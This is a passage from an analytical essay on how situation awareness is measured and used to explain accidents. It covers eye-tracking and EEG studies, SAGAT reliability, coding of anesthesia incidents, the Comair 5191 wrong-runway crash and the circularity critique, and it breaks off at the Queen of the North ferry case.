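Jones (1997), in *Reducing Situation Awareness Errors in Air Traffic Control*, used a method similar to the misleading indicators of 1992. Jones gave air traffic controllers false information in a realistic simulation, then supplied cues that contradicted it, to study *representational errors*. In these errors, a person perceives the facts correctly but misinterprets them because of a mistaken idea of the situation.

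Some of the cues were unexpected events, and others were the absence of something the controller expected. As a hypothetical example, a controller who wrongly believes an airplane is about to land might become suspicious when its pilot never asks to descend.

Jones predicted that unexpected events would affect situation awareness (SA) more than the absence of expected ones, but found no difference. Jones and Endsley (2000) reported the same result in *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments*. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that missing events are worse warnings than unexpected ones. Jones also stressed that SA errors are hard to prevent.

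The results supported Jones's other prediction, that cues which were bizarre given the controller's beliefs would have more effect than cues which were irrelevant to those beliefs. This fits the perceptual cycle, in which a schema affects how a person interprets new information. It also shows that the schema's influence is limited, because some contradictory information still affected the controllers.

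A controller who fails to detect an error may have missed the cue, or may have seen it and explained it away. The failure alone does not show where the process broke down, but an eye tracker can help to distinguish the two cases. A designer would want to make the cue more conspicuous in the first case and its meaning clearer in the second.

### Looking without taking it in

An eye tracker records where a person looks, in what order and for how long. The most common summary is the share of time spent looking at each display, which doesn't show when the person looked. A pilot may spend 30% of a flight looking at the main display and still not look at it for a minute after an important change.

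Other summaries of eye-tracking data keep information about when the pilot looked. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes measures of how long a pilot goes without looking at a given display and whether the pilot looks at a display after a particular event. On Flight 006, the first measure would have shown how long the captain went without looking at his attitude indicator, which the investigators could only infer.

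To infer what a person knew from any of these records, a researcher has to assume that the person was attending to what they were looking at, took in the information and understood it. Mumaw and Billman give reasons to doubt each assumption. Pilots' minds wander, especially when they have to monitor something for a long time. A pilot looking at the airspeed may be concentrating on a complicated radio message. People also miss what they do not expect. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, almost half the viewers following the action in a video failed to notice unexpected events in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through.

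Eye tracking can also understate what people take in, because they pick up some information without looking straight at it. For example, a pilot may notice out of the corner of an eye that the altitude is changing quickly. An eye tracker would record the glance that usually follows, but not what prompted it.

Mumaw and Billman's best example comes from a 2007 study by Mumaw, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens. Twenty pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400. During the cruise, the researchers put the automation into a mode that would hold the airplane's altitude when it was time to descend. The display showed the name of this mode. Four pilots made sure they had the correct mode before the descent was due. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode on the display but did not change it.

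A researcher who counted a look as awareness would conclude that those nine knew about the problem. Many of the pilots whose airplanes failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. Some may have looked at the letters without registering them, and so lacked what Endsley calls Level 1 awareness. Others may have read the letters correctly but expected a normal descent because they did not know what the mode would do. They would have lacked Levels 2 and 3 because of a gap in fixed knowledge, which Endsley does not count as SA. The researchers therefore also asked pilots how each mode behaves.

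In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, Li, Li and Lyu (2025) apply the same reasoning to controllers in digital towers. They use Endsley's theory and eye-tracking data to classify failures to detect warnings.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the "gold standard" of evidence, since a pilot who changes the mode has probably noticed and understood it. This works well when a scenario demands an action, but badly for an overseer during the hours when the right action is to do nothing. Even when an action is needed, a pilot may press the right button from habit. They recommend measuring the earlier steps as well.

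### What people say while they work

A *verbal protocol* is a record of a person thinking aloud. It can capture reasoning, which an eye tracker cannot. Ana and Ben, the controllers watching the climbing freighter, looked at the same labels for the same length of time. If they had been thinking aloud, Ana might have said that 1,500 feet a minute for six minutes makes 9,000 feet, and a listener would have known why she expected no conflict.

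A researcher who asks operators to explain their thinking as they work has to assume that what they say reflects the thinking that guides the work. The researcher also can't treat silence as ignorance, because experienced people do many things without putting them into words. Talking may also change the task. If Adams and Pew were right that people can think carefully about only one thing at a time, a busy pilot who has to explain himself will have less attention for the flight. Researchers can ask for the explanation afterwards, but then they depend on the pilot's memory. Mumaw and Billman prefer speech that is already part of the job, such as calling out a change of mode to the other pilot.

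Recordings of ordinary crew conversation avoid the extra task. In *Team cognition in the cockpit*, Orasanu and Fischer (1992) analyzed the talk of professional crews during simulated emergencies to find out whether certain features of it distinguished crews that performed well from those that performed badly, and whether crew size affected how members talked through a problem.

This kind of comparison can show that good crews talk differently, but it cannot by itself show that they know more. People speak to inform a listener, so two pilots who can both see a warning may not mention it. A crew member may also hear something without fully understanding it. On Flight 006, the first officer told the captain that the airplane was banking right, but the captain apparently still did not know how steep the bank was. Studying talk is also difficult when an overseer works alone, because that person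 may say nothing all shift.

### Four studies out of ten

Researchers can test directly how well process measures reflect knowledge by measuring both in the same people. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 25 articles that each included at least one bodily measurement, most often eye tracking, and at least one direct test or rating of SA. Ten of the eye-tracking studies used SAGAT or a variant of it, and four of those found a significant correlation between the scores and at least one eye-tracking metric.

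According to the 2026 meta-review *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Zhang and colleagues found correlations for measures that depend on where people choose to look, such as the number of fixations and the time spent looking at an object, but none for blinking or pupil size.

Significant results in four out of ten studies are weak evidence of how closely looking and knowing are related, because a fairly strong relationship could produce a similar count to a weak one with some false positives added. If the true correlation were 0.4 and each study tested one metric with 20 participants, only about 42% of the studies would find a significant result, because small samples often miss real effects. If there were no relationship and each study tested five unrelated metrics, about 23% would still find at least one significant correlation by chance.

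Even a correlation known to be weak has several possible explanations. The process measure may be poor, for example because an eye tracker loses the eyes in bright light. The knowledge test may be poor because it has too few questions or questions about things that do not matter. Or both measures may be good, and where operators look may be only weakly related to what they know.

A standard formula shows how these explanations can produce the same number. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The figures below are invented.

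| Explanation | Reliability of process measure | Reliability of knowledge test | True correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor process measure | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Poor knowledge test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Two different things measured well | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Researchers can estimate a measure's reliability by checking whether the same people score well on both the odd-numbered and the even-numbered trials, for instance. A reliable measure can still be a poor one. For example, an eye tracker can record blinks almost perfectly, but blinking may have nothing to do with what a person knows.

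### Six dials and 86 students

In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (2018), de Winter, Eisma and colleagues argued that the freeze probe, a knowledge test, is flawed because it depends on memory, interrupts the task and gives only a few readings of something that changes constantly. They proposed measuring SA from eye movements, scored against what is happening in front of the person, because the same frequent shifts of gaze could indicate good awareness on a road full of hazards but distraction on an empty one.

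One study used data from 86 university students who watched six dials with moving pointers. The students pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. After each of seven 90-second videos, the screen went blank and the students drew where each pointer had been.

The researchers compared three scores. The performance score was the share of crossings for which a student pressed the bar within half a second. The gaze score was the share of crossings for which the student looked at the right dial within half a second. The freeze-probe score was the share of the 42 drawn pointers that were on the correct side of the threshold. Across students, performance correlated at 0.78 with the gaze score and 0.20 with the freeze-probe score.

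Much of the impressive 0.78 follows from the task. To respond to a crossing, a student normally had to be looking at the dial when it happened, and the researchers scored the look and the press over the same one-second window. The gaze score therefore partly measures task performance itself. De Winter and colleagues warn that SAGAT's stronger correlations with performance may come from comparing it with tests that closely resemble it, but the same objection applies to their own result.

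The figures for individual crossings are more modest.

| | Pressed the bar | Did not press |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the dial | 20,839 (61%) | 13,445 (39%) |
| Did not look | 5,208 (28%) | 13,135 (72%) |

Looking clearly helped, but students did not respond in 39% of the cases in which they looked at the right dial at about the right time. In some of these cases they probably glanced just before or after the crossing, and in others they may have looked without noticing it. Not all of the 5,208 presses without a look show that students saw the crossing in their peripheral vision, because there was about one crossing a second and a press meant for one dial could easily count for another.

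The freeze probe did badly because its scores were unreliable, which has little to do with eye movements. The average score was 57.7%, when guessing would have given 50%. If every student had had a 57.7% chance of getting each of the 42 answers right, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. The actual figure was 8.6. Luck could therefore account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the scores, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.2, or a little higher if some dials were harder to remember than others. A test that unreliable could hardly correlate above about 0.46 with anything, however closely knowledge and performance were related.

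The experiment is consistent with the explanation that the knowledge test was poor, at least for these dials, but it is weaker evidence against SAGAT in general. The pointers moved at random, so the students had little reason to remember where a pointer had been and could not predict where it would go. When asked which dial they would respond to next, they were right 17.1% of the time, almost exactly the one in six expected from guessing. By contrast, an air traffic controller who knows a freighter's altitude and climb rate can use them for several minutes.

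De Winter and colleagues reply that researchers often use SAGAT with simple questions, such as where the aircraft are. They also accept that people would probably remember more in a meaningful task. A 2010 study they build on supports this. Moore and Gugerty found that air traffic controllers who spent more of their time looking at important aircraft did better both at the task and on SAGAT.

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis counts against the objections about memory and interruption, but it does not resolve the objection that a few freezes cannot track awareness from second to second. Gaze can be recorded continuously, although de Winter and colleagues concede that a sizeable share of road collisions involve drivers who looked but failed to see.

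They also point out that people supervising automation act only occasionally, so their performance often can't be used as a measure. This is a good reason to keep a continuous record. It also means that gaze scores that predict how often people press a button may not predict whether an operator understands a machine that needs no input.

### Signals from the brain and body

Two studies from 2025 tried to predict knowledge from physiological signals. Both used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of simplified piloting tasks, and checked the signals against freeze probes.

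In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Mica Endsley, tested two ways of recording brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical signals at the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to track oxygen in the blood. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark (2025) combined six kinds of sensor.

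| | Festa and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 with EEG and 24 with fNIRS, 18 of them in both groups | 31 |
| Signals | EEG, fNIRS | EEG, fNIRS, eye tracking, heart activity, breathing, skin conductance |
| Knowledge test | SAGAT | 18 yes-or-no questions at each of 12 freezes |
| Main result | An EEG index of engagement predicted SA, and fNIRS did not | The signals predicted Level 3 and total SA best, and Level 2 worst |

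Festa and colleagues found that the EEG index still predicted SA after they allowed for workload, task difficulty, performance and individual differences. Allowing for workload matters because many bodily signals rise and fall with it, so a researcher could easily mistake a sign of effort for a sign of knowledge.

People who only monitored the automation had SA scores about half as high as those of people doing the task. EEG distinguished the two conditions with 76% accuracy. That accuracy is for classifying people as active or monitoring, not for detecting who had lost awareness. How good it is also depends on how common each condition was. If they were equally common, guessing would be right half the time, but if there were three active periods for each monitoring period, always answering "active" would be right 75% of the time.

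Smith and colleagues tried to predict the score itself. They measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than giving everyone the average. On observations not used to fit them, their models reached 0.14 for Level 1, 0.00 for Level 2, 0.26 for Level 3 and 0.36 for the total.

They conclude that the signals carry useful information about all three levels, because their models did better than models built on shuffled scores. For Level 2 this is true only in a narrow sense. A model built on shuffled scores will usually do worse than simply predicting the average score, so another model can beat it and still be of no practical use. Using these signals to detect when an operator had stopped understanding the situation would work no better than assuming that every operator understood it equally well.

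The knowledge test may explain part of this. At each freeze, the score for a level depended on six yes-or-no questions, and someone who guessed every answer would get at least five right about 11% of the time. Sensors can't predict lucky guesses, which affected the total less because it depended on 18 answers. That alone would make the total easier to predict.

To produce a wide range of SA, Smith and colleagues varied the number of events and told participants before each trial whether the payment for correct answers would double. Both changes could affect the heart or the brain directly, so the signals may have predicted the scores partly because they reflected how busy or how well paid a trial was. The payments also gave participants a reason to memorize facts for the test, which they might not do at work.

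Smith and colleagues found eye tracking and EEG especially useful for predicting Level 3 and total scores. This is hard to explain if eye movements reveal only perception, as several reviews hold. People who are thinking ahead may look around differently, or the Level 3 questions may have been better at separating attentive people from inattentive ones. The result is a reason not to assume that each signal corresponds to one of Endsley's levels.

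In both studies, the researchers judged the sensor signals by how well they matched freeze-probe scores. A signal trained to match those scores can at best predict what the probe measures, so the researchers had in effect chosen Endsley's meaning of SA before they attached the sensors.

### When looking and knowing differ

Some mismatches between process and knowledge are too systematic to be measurement error. One example is the nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did not change it. The eye tracker presumably worked, and their failure to act made sense if they did not know what the mode would do, so better equipment would not have removed the mismatch.

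De Winter and colleagues describe a different kind of mismatch in a 2009 study by Guy Walker and colleagues. Teams planned a task using voice alone, or voice with video or shared data. SAGAT scores fell as the equipment became richer. The proposed explanation was that people had less to remember when the equipment held the information. If that is right, the test correctly showed that people knew less, but a designer relying only on the scores would have removed the better tools.

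In Festa and colleagues' study, one of the fNIRS measures predicted how well people did the task but was unrelated to their SAGAT scores. The measure therefore did well if researchers judge it by its ability to predict performance, as de Winter and colleagues judged gaze, but failed if they judge it as a measure of knowledge.

A researcher could test whether looking and knowing are separate by changing one and leaving the other alone. Suppose a pilot tells half of a group of controllers by radio when the freighter will reach 33,000 feet, as happened with Dev, while the other half have to work it out from the screen. The radio call should improve the first half's knowledge although they have hardly looked at the label. Even with a good eye tracker and a good knowledge test, the correlation between looking and knowing should therefore be weaker across the whole group than among the controllers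 who had only the screen. A researcher who saw only the correlation for the whole group might wrongly conclude that one of the measures had failed.

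## Accident investigations and what counts as a failure

Accident investigators almost never have a freeze probe or an eye-tracking record, so they have to work out what people knew, and how they went about finding it out, from recordings, wreckage and survivors' memories. They also see only accidents and near misses, so they rarely learn of cases where an operator skipped a check and nothing went wrong.

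### Four ways to change a syringe

An anesthesiologist is giving a patient remifentanil, a powerful painkiller, from a syringe on an electric pump. The syringe runs out, and the anesthesiologist fits a new one that a nurse has prepared. In all four cases below, the anesthesiologist believes the patient is getting the drug.

| | The belief is true | The belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sound assessment | Asks the nurse whether the drug is in the syringe and checks the pump's display. The drug is flowing. | Asks the same question and checks the same display. The display shows a normal flow, but the pump has a fault and delivers nothing. |
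| Poor assessment | Fits the syringe without asking. It contains the drug. | Fits the syringe without asking. It contains only saline. |

The case at the bottom right is a real one, which Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) took from an anonymous German reporting system for *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*. The nurse had said the syringe was prepared, and the drug's ampoule and label were lying beside it. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose, and the reason became clear only when the nurse came back and asked whether the anesthesiologist had added the drug.

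Under either definition, the anesthesiologist who asks and is right has good SA, and the one who does not ask and is wrong has poor SA. The definitions give different results for the one who asks but is misled by the pump and the one who does not ask but is right by luck. Endsley defines SA as a state of knowledge, so the misled anesthesiologist lacks it and the lucky one has it. Adams, Tenney and Pew include both the knowledge and the process of acquiring it, so the misled anesthesiologist's SA is good as a process but poor as knowledge, and the lucky one's is the reverse.

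Under Endsley's definition, an investigator can therefore be correct in saying that someone "lost situation awareness" even if that person did everything right. The wider definition allows the statement to be true of someone who was not mistaken about anything.

People also seldom file reports when a skipped check does no harm. Suppose the anesthesiologists at a hospital fit 1,000 syringes without asking, and three contain only saline. Someone who reads the three reports will find a skipped check in each, but will not learn that 997 other skipped checks did no harm. Three in 1,000 may still be far too many, but a reader cannot calculate the rate from the reports alone.

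### Sorting errors by level

In *Sources of situation awareness errors in aviation* (1996), Jones and Endsley classified errors in 143 incidents reported voluntarily to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. They put 76.3% of the errors at Level 1, 20.3% at Level 2 and 3.4% at Level 3. In 35% of all errors, nearly half of those at Level 1, the information was available but the person did not attend to it.

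They used a taxonomy by Endsley that divides the three levels into ten types of error. The last column below classifies each type by what its name describes.

| Level | Type of error | What the name describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data not available | The supply of information |
| 1 | Data hard to discriminate or detect | The supply of information |
| 1 | Failure to monitor or observe data | A process |
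| 1 | Misperception of data | A process |
| 1 | Memory loss | A process |
| 2 | Missing or incomplete mental model | Stored knowledge |
| 2 | Use of an incorrect mental model | Stored knowledge and its use |
| 2 | Over-reliance on default values | A process |
| 3 | Missing or incomplete mental model | Stored knowledge |
| 3 | Over-projection of current trends | A process |

None of the ten names describes a false belief about the situation. Half describe something a person did badly, such as monitoring or remembering, and three concern the fairly fixed knowledge that Endsley does not count as SA. This is consistent with her definition, because the level identifies the kind of knowledge that was missing and the type gives the reason. But Jones and Endsley's 35% is therefore a count of failures in situation assessment, even though it appears under the heading of Level 1 SA. A designer who saw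 only the 76.3% could not tell whether pilots needed more information or help attending to what they had.

The taxonomy also covers only the right-hand column of the syringe table. The lucky anesthesiologist made no SA error, so they would get no code. The one misled by the pump would get a code, probably "data not available", despite having checked everything a reasonable person would check.

### Two hundred incidents in anesthesia

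Schulz and colleagues applied the same taxonomy to 200 consecutive reports from anesthesia and critical care. Two experts independently identified the critical action in each case, such as giving the wrong drug or failing to act. They then decided whether inadequate SA was associated with it and, if so, at which level. They found an SA error in 163 cases (81.5%).

*Frequency and Type of Situational Awareness Errors Contributing to Death and Brain Damage* gives similar figures for 198 malpractice claims in which reviewers found an SA error. Schulz and colleagues reported percentages of all 200 incidents, so the table also shows them as percentages of the 163 errors, which is the fairer comparison.

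| | Aviation incidents | Anesthesia incidents, share of all 200 | Anesthesia incidents, share of the 163 errors | Malpractice claims with an SA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76.3% | 38.0% | 46.6% | 42% |
| Level 2 | 20.3% | 31.5% | 38.7% | 29% |
| Level 3 | 3.4% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 29% |

Schulz and colleagues suggest two reasons why errors of perception make up a smaller share of failures in medicine than in aviation. Hospitals vary more than airlines in how they train and staff their teams, which could produce more errors of understanding. Also, a pilot always has an altimeter, whereas an anesthesiologist has to decide which information to seek and whether it justifies an invasive procedure.

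Part of the difference may come from the coding. The two experts agreed on whether there was an SA error in 90% of cases, but two people who each said yes at random four times out of five would agree in 68%. The experts agreed on the level in only 67% of cases. If a patient has no arterial line, a tube that allows continuous measurement of blood pressure, one expert may code the missing information at Level 1, while another may code the decision not to insert the line at Level 2 or 3. When related errors occurred at several levels, the experts' rule was to record only the lowest, so the totals also understate how often people misunderstood what was happening.

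The codes can also make an institution's problem look like a person's failure. In one case, staff moved a patient after surgery without a monitor, and on arrival the patient's systolic blood pressure was only 60. The code was "failure to monitor". According to the report, that operating room had no transport monitor, and fetching one from elsewhere took time. Schulz and colleagues discuss this shortage, but their totals don't show it.

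The 81.5% figure cannot show how much SA errors contribute to incidents, because nobody coded a comparable set of uneventful operations. Schulz and colleagues warn that voluntary reports do not reliably reflect the number or types of incidents that occur. *Three Quarters of Preventable Patient Harm Stems from Situation Awareness Breakdowns*, published by the patient-safety foundation APSF, is much less cautious and describes at least three quarters of errors in medicine as "human errors, or ultimately situation awareness errors". If the two terms are interchangeable, calling a human error an SA error does not help explain it.

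In the malpractice study, patients or their families received payment in 85% of the claims with an SA error and 46% of the others. The claims labeled with an SA error may be those where care was poor, which insurers are more likely to settle or lose. Reviewers may also be more likely to find an SA error when the care looks bad for other reasons.

### The wrong runway at Lexington

Before dawn on August 27, 2006, Comair Flight 5191, a Bombardier regional jet with 50 people aboard, tried to take off from Lexington, Kentucky. The controller had assigned runway 22, which was about 7,000 feet long, but the crew used runway 26, which was unlit and 3,500 feet long. The airplane ran off the end, and everyone aboard died except the first officer.

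| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 5:58:50 | The pilots set the markers on their heading indicators to 227°, the direction of runway 22. |
| 6:02:01 | The first officer reports ready to taxi. The controller sends the flight to runway 22, which allows it to cross runway 26 without stopping. |
| 6:03:16 to 6:03:56 | The pilots talk about something unrelated to the flight. |
| 6:04:33 | The captain stops at the holding line for runway 26. |
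| 6:05:15 | The first officer reports ready, and the controller clears the flight for takeoff. Neither mentions a runway number. |
| 6:05:24 | The airplane starts to cross the line. |
| 6:05:58 | The airplane is on runway 26, heading about 266°. The captain hands the controls to the first officer. |
| 6:06:16 | The first officer says that it "is weird with no lights", and the captain agrees. |
| 6:06:32 | The captain says "whoa". About a second later the airplane hits an earth bank beyond the runway. |

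The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives the probable cause as the crew's "failure to use available cues and aids" to identify their location while taxiing and "their failure to cross-check and verify" that they were on the correct runway. Both are omissions in situation assessment. Missing knowledge appears only among the contributing factors, where the investigators say that the unrelated conversation "resulted in a loss of positional awareness".

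The numbered findings separate the pilots' false belief from the checks they omitted. According to finding 4, the pilots believed they were on runway 22. According to finding 9, they failed to recognize the mistake because they did not cross-check their position, and confirmation bias probably influenced them. In *Flight Crew Performance*, his presentation to the board, Byrne (2007) explained this bias as a tendency to see features that support a mistaken perception and give less weight to those that contradict it. The pilots therefore took off because of a false belief, which they still held because they had not checked their position.

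The evidence about the checks is less direct than the wording suggests. Neither pilot confirmed the airplane's position aloud on the voice recording, but a pilot can look at a sign or a heading without saying so. A captain who misread the sign for runway 26 would also have failed to "use" it.

The role of the conversation is also uncertain. In finding 8, the investigators say it "likely contributed" to the loss of positional awareness, which is weaker wording than the "resulted in" used in the probable cause. The conversation ended 37 seconds before the airplane stopped at the line and almost a minute and a half before it crossed the line. It may have kept the pilots from following their progress along the taxiway, but they had time afterwards to recover.

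The controller made the same mistake about the runway. He did not watch the takeoff because he had turned to an administrative task, and when he raised the alarm he said the airplane was taking off from runway 22. The investigators found that he did not consistently watch takeoffs. On earlier shifts, like the lucky anesthesiologist, he had presumably often held a true belief about an airplane without having checked.

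### What a careful crew could have known

In finding 7, the NTSB says the airport and cockpit had enough cues for the crew to reach runway 22. These included signs, runway markings and the heading markers, which were 39 degrees off the airplane's actual heading when it lined up. In Adams and Pew's terms, the NTSB held that the crew's actual awareness fell short of the ideal.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, argued in its submission to the NTSB that the equipment and information were much worse than this implies. It pointed out that the crew's chart showed a taxiway leading to runway 22 that was barricaded. A notice about the closure had been in the airport's recorded broadcast during the previous six days, but was missing from the two recordings available to the crew that morning. Other pilots had found the area confusing. The first officer of an American Eagle flight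 that left minutes earlier said he was confused for "just a split second", until he saw the sign for runway 22.

The NTSB accepted that the chart was wrong and the notice was missing, but concluded that the crew could have found their way without the notice. This is a reasonable answer to whether a careful crew could have succeeded, but it does not explain why this crew expected to be somewhere else.

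In *A STAMP Analysis of the LEX Comair 5191 Accident*, Nelson (2008) tried to explain why the crew mistook runway 26 for runway 22. Nelson was a pilot who did safety work for ALPA, and Sidney Dekker supervised his thesis. He argued that the view from the holding line for runway 26 closely resembled what the captain would have remembered of the line for runway 22, with darkness to the left and a short row of red lights slightly left of straight ahead. The red lights that morning were on a barricade. The first officer had also seen many lights out two nights before, so an unlit runway was less of a warning to him than usual. Nelson worked from a plan of the airport and his own experience there, so he could show that the mistake was understandable but not that it happened in this way.

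He also noted that Comair had no procedure for comparing the airplane's heading with the runway's. The NTSB concluded that airlines should require pilots to confirm that they are at the correct runway. The crew had therefore omitted a sensible check that their airline had not specified. But they did break a rule against irrelevant conversation while taxiing. Whether their assessment was poor overall depends on whether the standard is what the rules required, what most pilots did, or what would have prevented the accident.

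Two other flights took off from runway 22 within about four minutes of Flight 5191 starting to taxi, so the cues were good enough for some crews. But even if three in ten crews would have chosen the wrong runway, two crews in a row would both choose correctly about half the time.

Board member Deborah Hersman agreed that the pilots' failure to notice the cues was the primary cause but wanted to add nine contributing factors. One was the controller's fatigue, according to Insurance Journal's *Official Blames Safety Flaws in U.S. Aviation System for Comair Crash* (2007). The other investigators thought he was probably tired but could not determine how much this affected his decision not to watch.

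### Whether the explanation is circular

John Flach warned in 1995 that explanations of this kind can be circular. An investigator says that a pilot lost SA because he was complacent, then cites the lost SA as evidence of the complacency. Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader charge in 2004. As Carsten and Vanderhaegen summarize it in a 2015 editorial, people attribute an error to a lack of SA, then cite the error as evidence of that lack.

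Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeated Flach's argument and named the Lexington investigation as an example. People did explain the accident this way at the time. ALPA wrote that the crew's "degraded situational awareness resulted in the inadvertent departure off runway 26". But neither "complacency" nor "situation awareness" appears in the probable cause or the 28 findings. The investigators also had evidence of the crew's false belief that did not depend on the crash. The pilots had set their heading markers for runway 22 and named that runway several times, then lined up on runway 26 without comment. That evidence would have been just as good if the controller had noticed in time and stopped them.

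The charge of circularity is stronger against the claim that the pilots did not cross-check. The investigators had little direct evidence of where the pilots looked, so they had to reason partly from the pilots' failure to discover the mistake. An investigator who focuses on a crew's process rather than its knowledge can therefore make the same circular argument, by inferring from the crew's error that it did not check.

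Dekker's other argument is about hindsight, and he describes a loss of SA as the difference between "what you knew then versus what I know now". Anyone who knows how an accident ended can pick out the one sign that mattered and ask why the crew missed it. At 6:04 that morning, the sign for runway 26 was one of many things in view, and the pilots had no particular reason to doubt where they were. Schulz and colleagues make a similar point about their own cases and say that their method usually cannot determine whether an individual was responsible.

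Hindsight makes it easy to find something that a person did not know, but it does not make the finding false. For example, investigators can be right that pilots did not know they were on the wrong runway, even though the investigators already knew the outcome. Hindsight distorts judgments about situation assessment more, because these depend on how noticeable a cue was and how much reason the person had to check. Researchers could measure the distortion by having one group of coders read incident reports with the endings removed, mixed with reports of uneventful cases, and comparing their codes with those of coders who know what happened.

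Charles Billings wrote in his commentary for Garland and Endsley that deficient SA "doesn't 'cause' anything", because SA is an abstraction. He thought that an accident might result from diverted attention, faulty perception of space or too little time to gather data, and that it was too easy to cite SA instead. Dekker reports that 85% of Australian accident reports in 1996 referred to a loss of SA. A designer can learn little about a particular accident from a phrase that is applied to so many.

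Billings's objection applies to the general term "situation awareness" but not to particular beliefs. The pilots' belief that they were on runway 22 explains why they opened the throttles on runway 26, and would have predicted it. Saying only that they lost situation awareness explains very little. Billings accepted that operators have an interpretation of the situation. Endsley's definition counts that interpretation as SA, so an investigator who uses it can give a causal explanation by stating what the person believed.

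### Measurements that nobody took

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008, arguing that researchers can measure SA through behavior, physiology and self-ratings, that SA is distinct from performance, and that claims about it are falsifiable. In a laboratory, researchers can avoid the circular reasoning by testing participants' knowledge before the automation fails and then checking whether those who knew less respond worse.

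Nobody tested what the crew of Flight 5191 knew at the holding line. The captain died, and the first officer told investigators he did not remember the crash, according to the aviation news publication AIN (2007). The heading markers come closest to a measurement, but they record which runway the pilots intended to use, not where they thought they were a few minutes later.

Laboratory findings can still help in a case like this. If experiments show that conversation makes people lose track of their position, it is more plausible that conversation did so here. Researchers could also put 30 crews in a simulator with the same chart and the same lights, freeze it at the holding line and ask which runway is ahead. If half the crews answered runway 22, the airport itself would seem to mislead crews. If only one did, an unusual lapse would be more likely. Either result would help establish how aware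 a typical crew could be, but not what this captain had noticed.

Parasuraman and colleagues therefore show that SA is not circular as a scientific concept, but an investigator who attributes a particular accident to poor SA may still be reasoning circularly. To avoid this, the investigator needs evidence, independent of the outcome, of what the person believed. The amount of such evidence that survives varies greatly between accidents.

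### Whether systems lose awareness

Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015), in *Broken components versus broken systems*, accept most of Dekker's criticism but want to keep the concept of SA. Following the distributed account, they argue that systems, rather than individuals, lose SA, and that investigators should therefore examine the exchanges between people and equipment first and individuals only if necessary.

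Salmon and colleagues' main example is a collision near Kerang, Australia, in 2007, when a truck drove into the path of a passenger train at a level crossing and 11 people on the train died. Official investigators found that the train, the truck, the road and the warning devices did not contribute to the collision, and could not determine why the driver had not responded to the warnings in time. A jury later acquitted him. He had driven the route once a week for seven years without meeting a train. According to Salmon and colleagues, he looked at the warning lights but did not perceive that they were flashing. They point instead to near misses at the crossing that nobody had communicated across the system, a risk assessment that did not raise enough concern, tight budgets and objects that hid the approaching train.

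This gives an investigator more to look for, some of which exists before the accident. A near miss that nobody passed on is a documented failure whether or not a collision follows. At Lexington, the airport had faxed the notice of the taxiway closure to Comair, but Comair did not include it in the crew's paperwork. Nelson traced the omission to Comair's notice supplier, which did not carry local notices, and to the airline's assumption that the airport's broadcast would cover them.

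Salmon and colleagues are less convincing when they say that their approach removes the circularity. They argue that the system lost SA because SA is an *emergent* property, one that arises from the parts working together, and that we know it is emergent because it cannot be reduced to individual minds. This describes what SA is but doesn't explain how an investigator would know that the system lost it at Kerang. If the only evidence were the collision, the reasoning would be as circular as before. Hindsight also remains a problem, because someone who knows the outcome can nearly always find a failed exchange in a system with hundreds of them. That exchange may not have mattered. The NTSB found, for example, that Comair's crew did not need the missing notice.

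Their account of the repairs at Kerang is also inconsistent. They criticize the authorities' addition of boom gates and extra warnings as an attempt to fix a broken driver, but they also count the delay in installing the gates among the system's failures. A gate changes what the driver needs to know, since a lowered gate is much harder to miss than a flashing light. Blaming the system and describing what one person failed to perceive can lead to the same improvement.

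At Lexington, too, the NTSB put the crew's omissions first but found that moving maps in cockpits, painted runway numbers at holding lines and stricter rules for takeoff clearances would help. ALPA attributed the takeoff to the crew's degraded awareness, but it also asked for some of the same markings, which it estimated would have cost less than $500 per intersection. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, Endsley replied to Dekker that the concept of situation awareness helps people improve designs and does not imply blaming the operator.

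## How courts and rules judge an overseer of automation

Accident investigators only have to explain what happened, but a court has to decide whether someone is guilty, and rule-writers have to state in advance what they expect of an overseer. Courts and rule-writers could require knowledge, such as knowing where the ship is, or conduct, such as checking its position. Courts in Canada and England have each convicted a ship's officer who let a ship run straight into an obstacle. Both convictions rested on conduct, and the English judge gave a shorter sentence because he thought the captain had not known what was ahead.

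### The missed turn at Sainty Point

Shortly after midnight on March 22, 2006, the ferry *Queen of the North* was heading down the coast of British Columbia on autopilot with 101 people aboard. Karl Lilgert, the fourth officer, was in charge of the bridge. The only other person there was a quartermaster with whom he had recently ended an affair. The ship should have turned at Sainty Point at about 12:07, but it kept going straight at 17.5 knots for 14 minutes, or about four nautical miles, and hit Gil Island. It sank, and two passengers died.

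In 2015, Roel van Winsen and Sidney Dekker cited Lilgert's case to warn that situation awareness (SA), a concept from human factors, had become a legal duty. They wrote that an operator was in jail because prosecutors had successfully argued "the dereliction of his duty to maintain SA".

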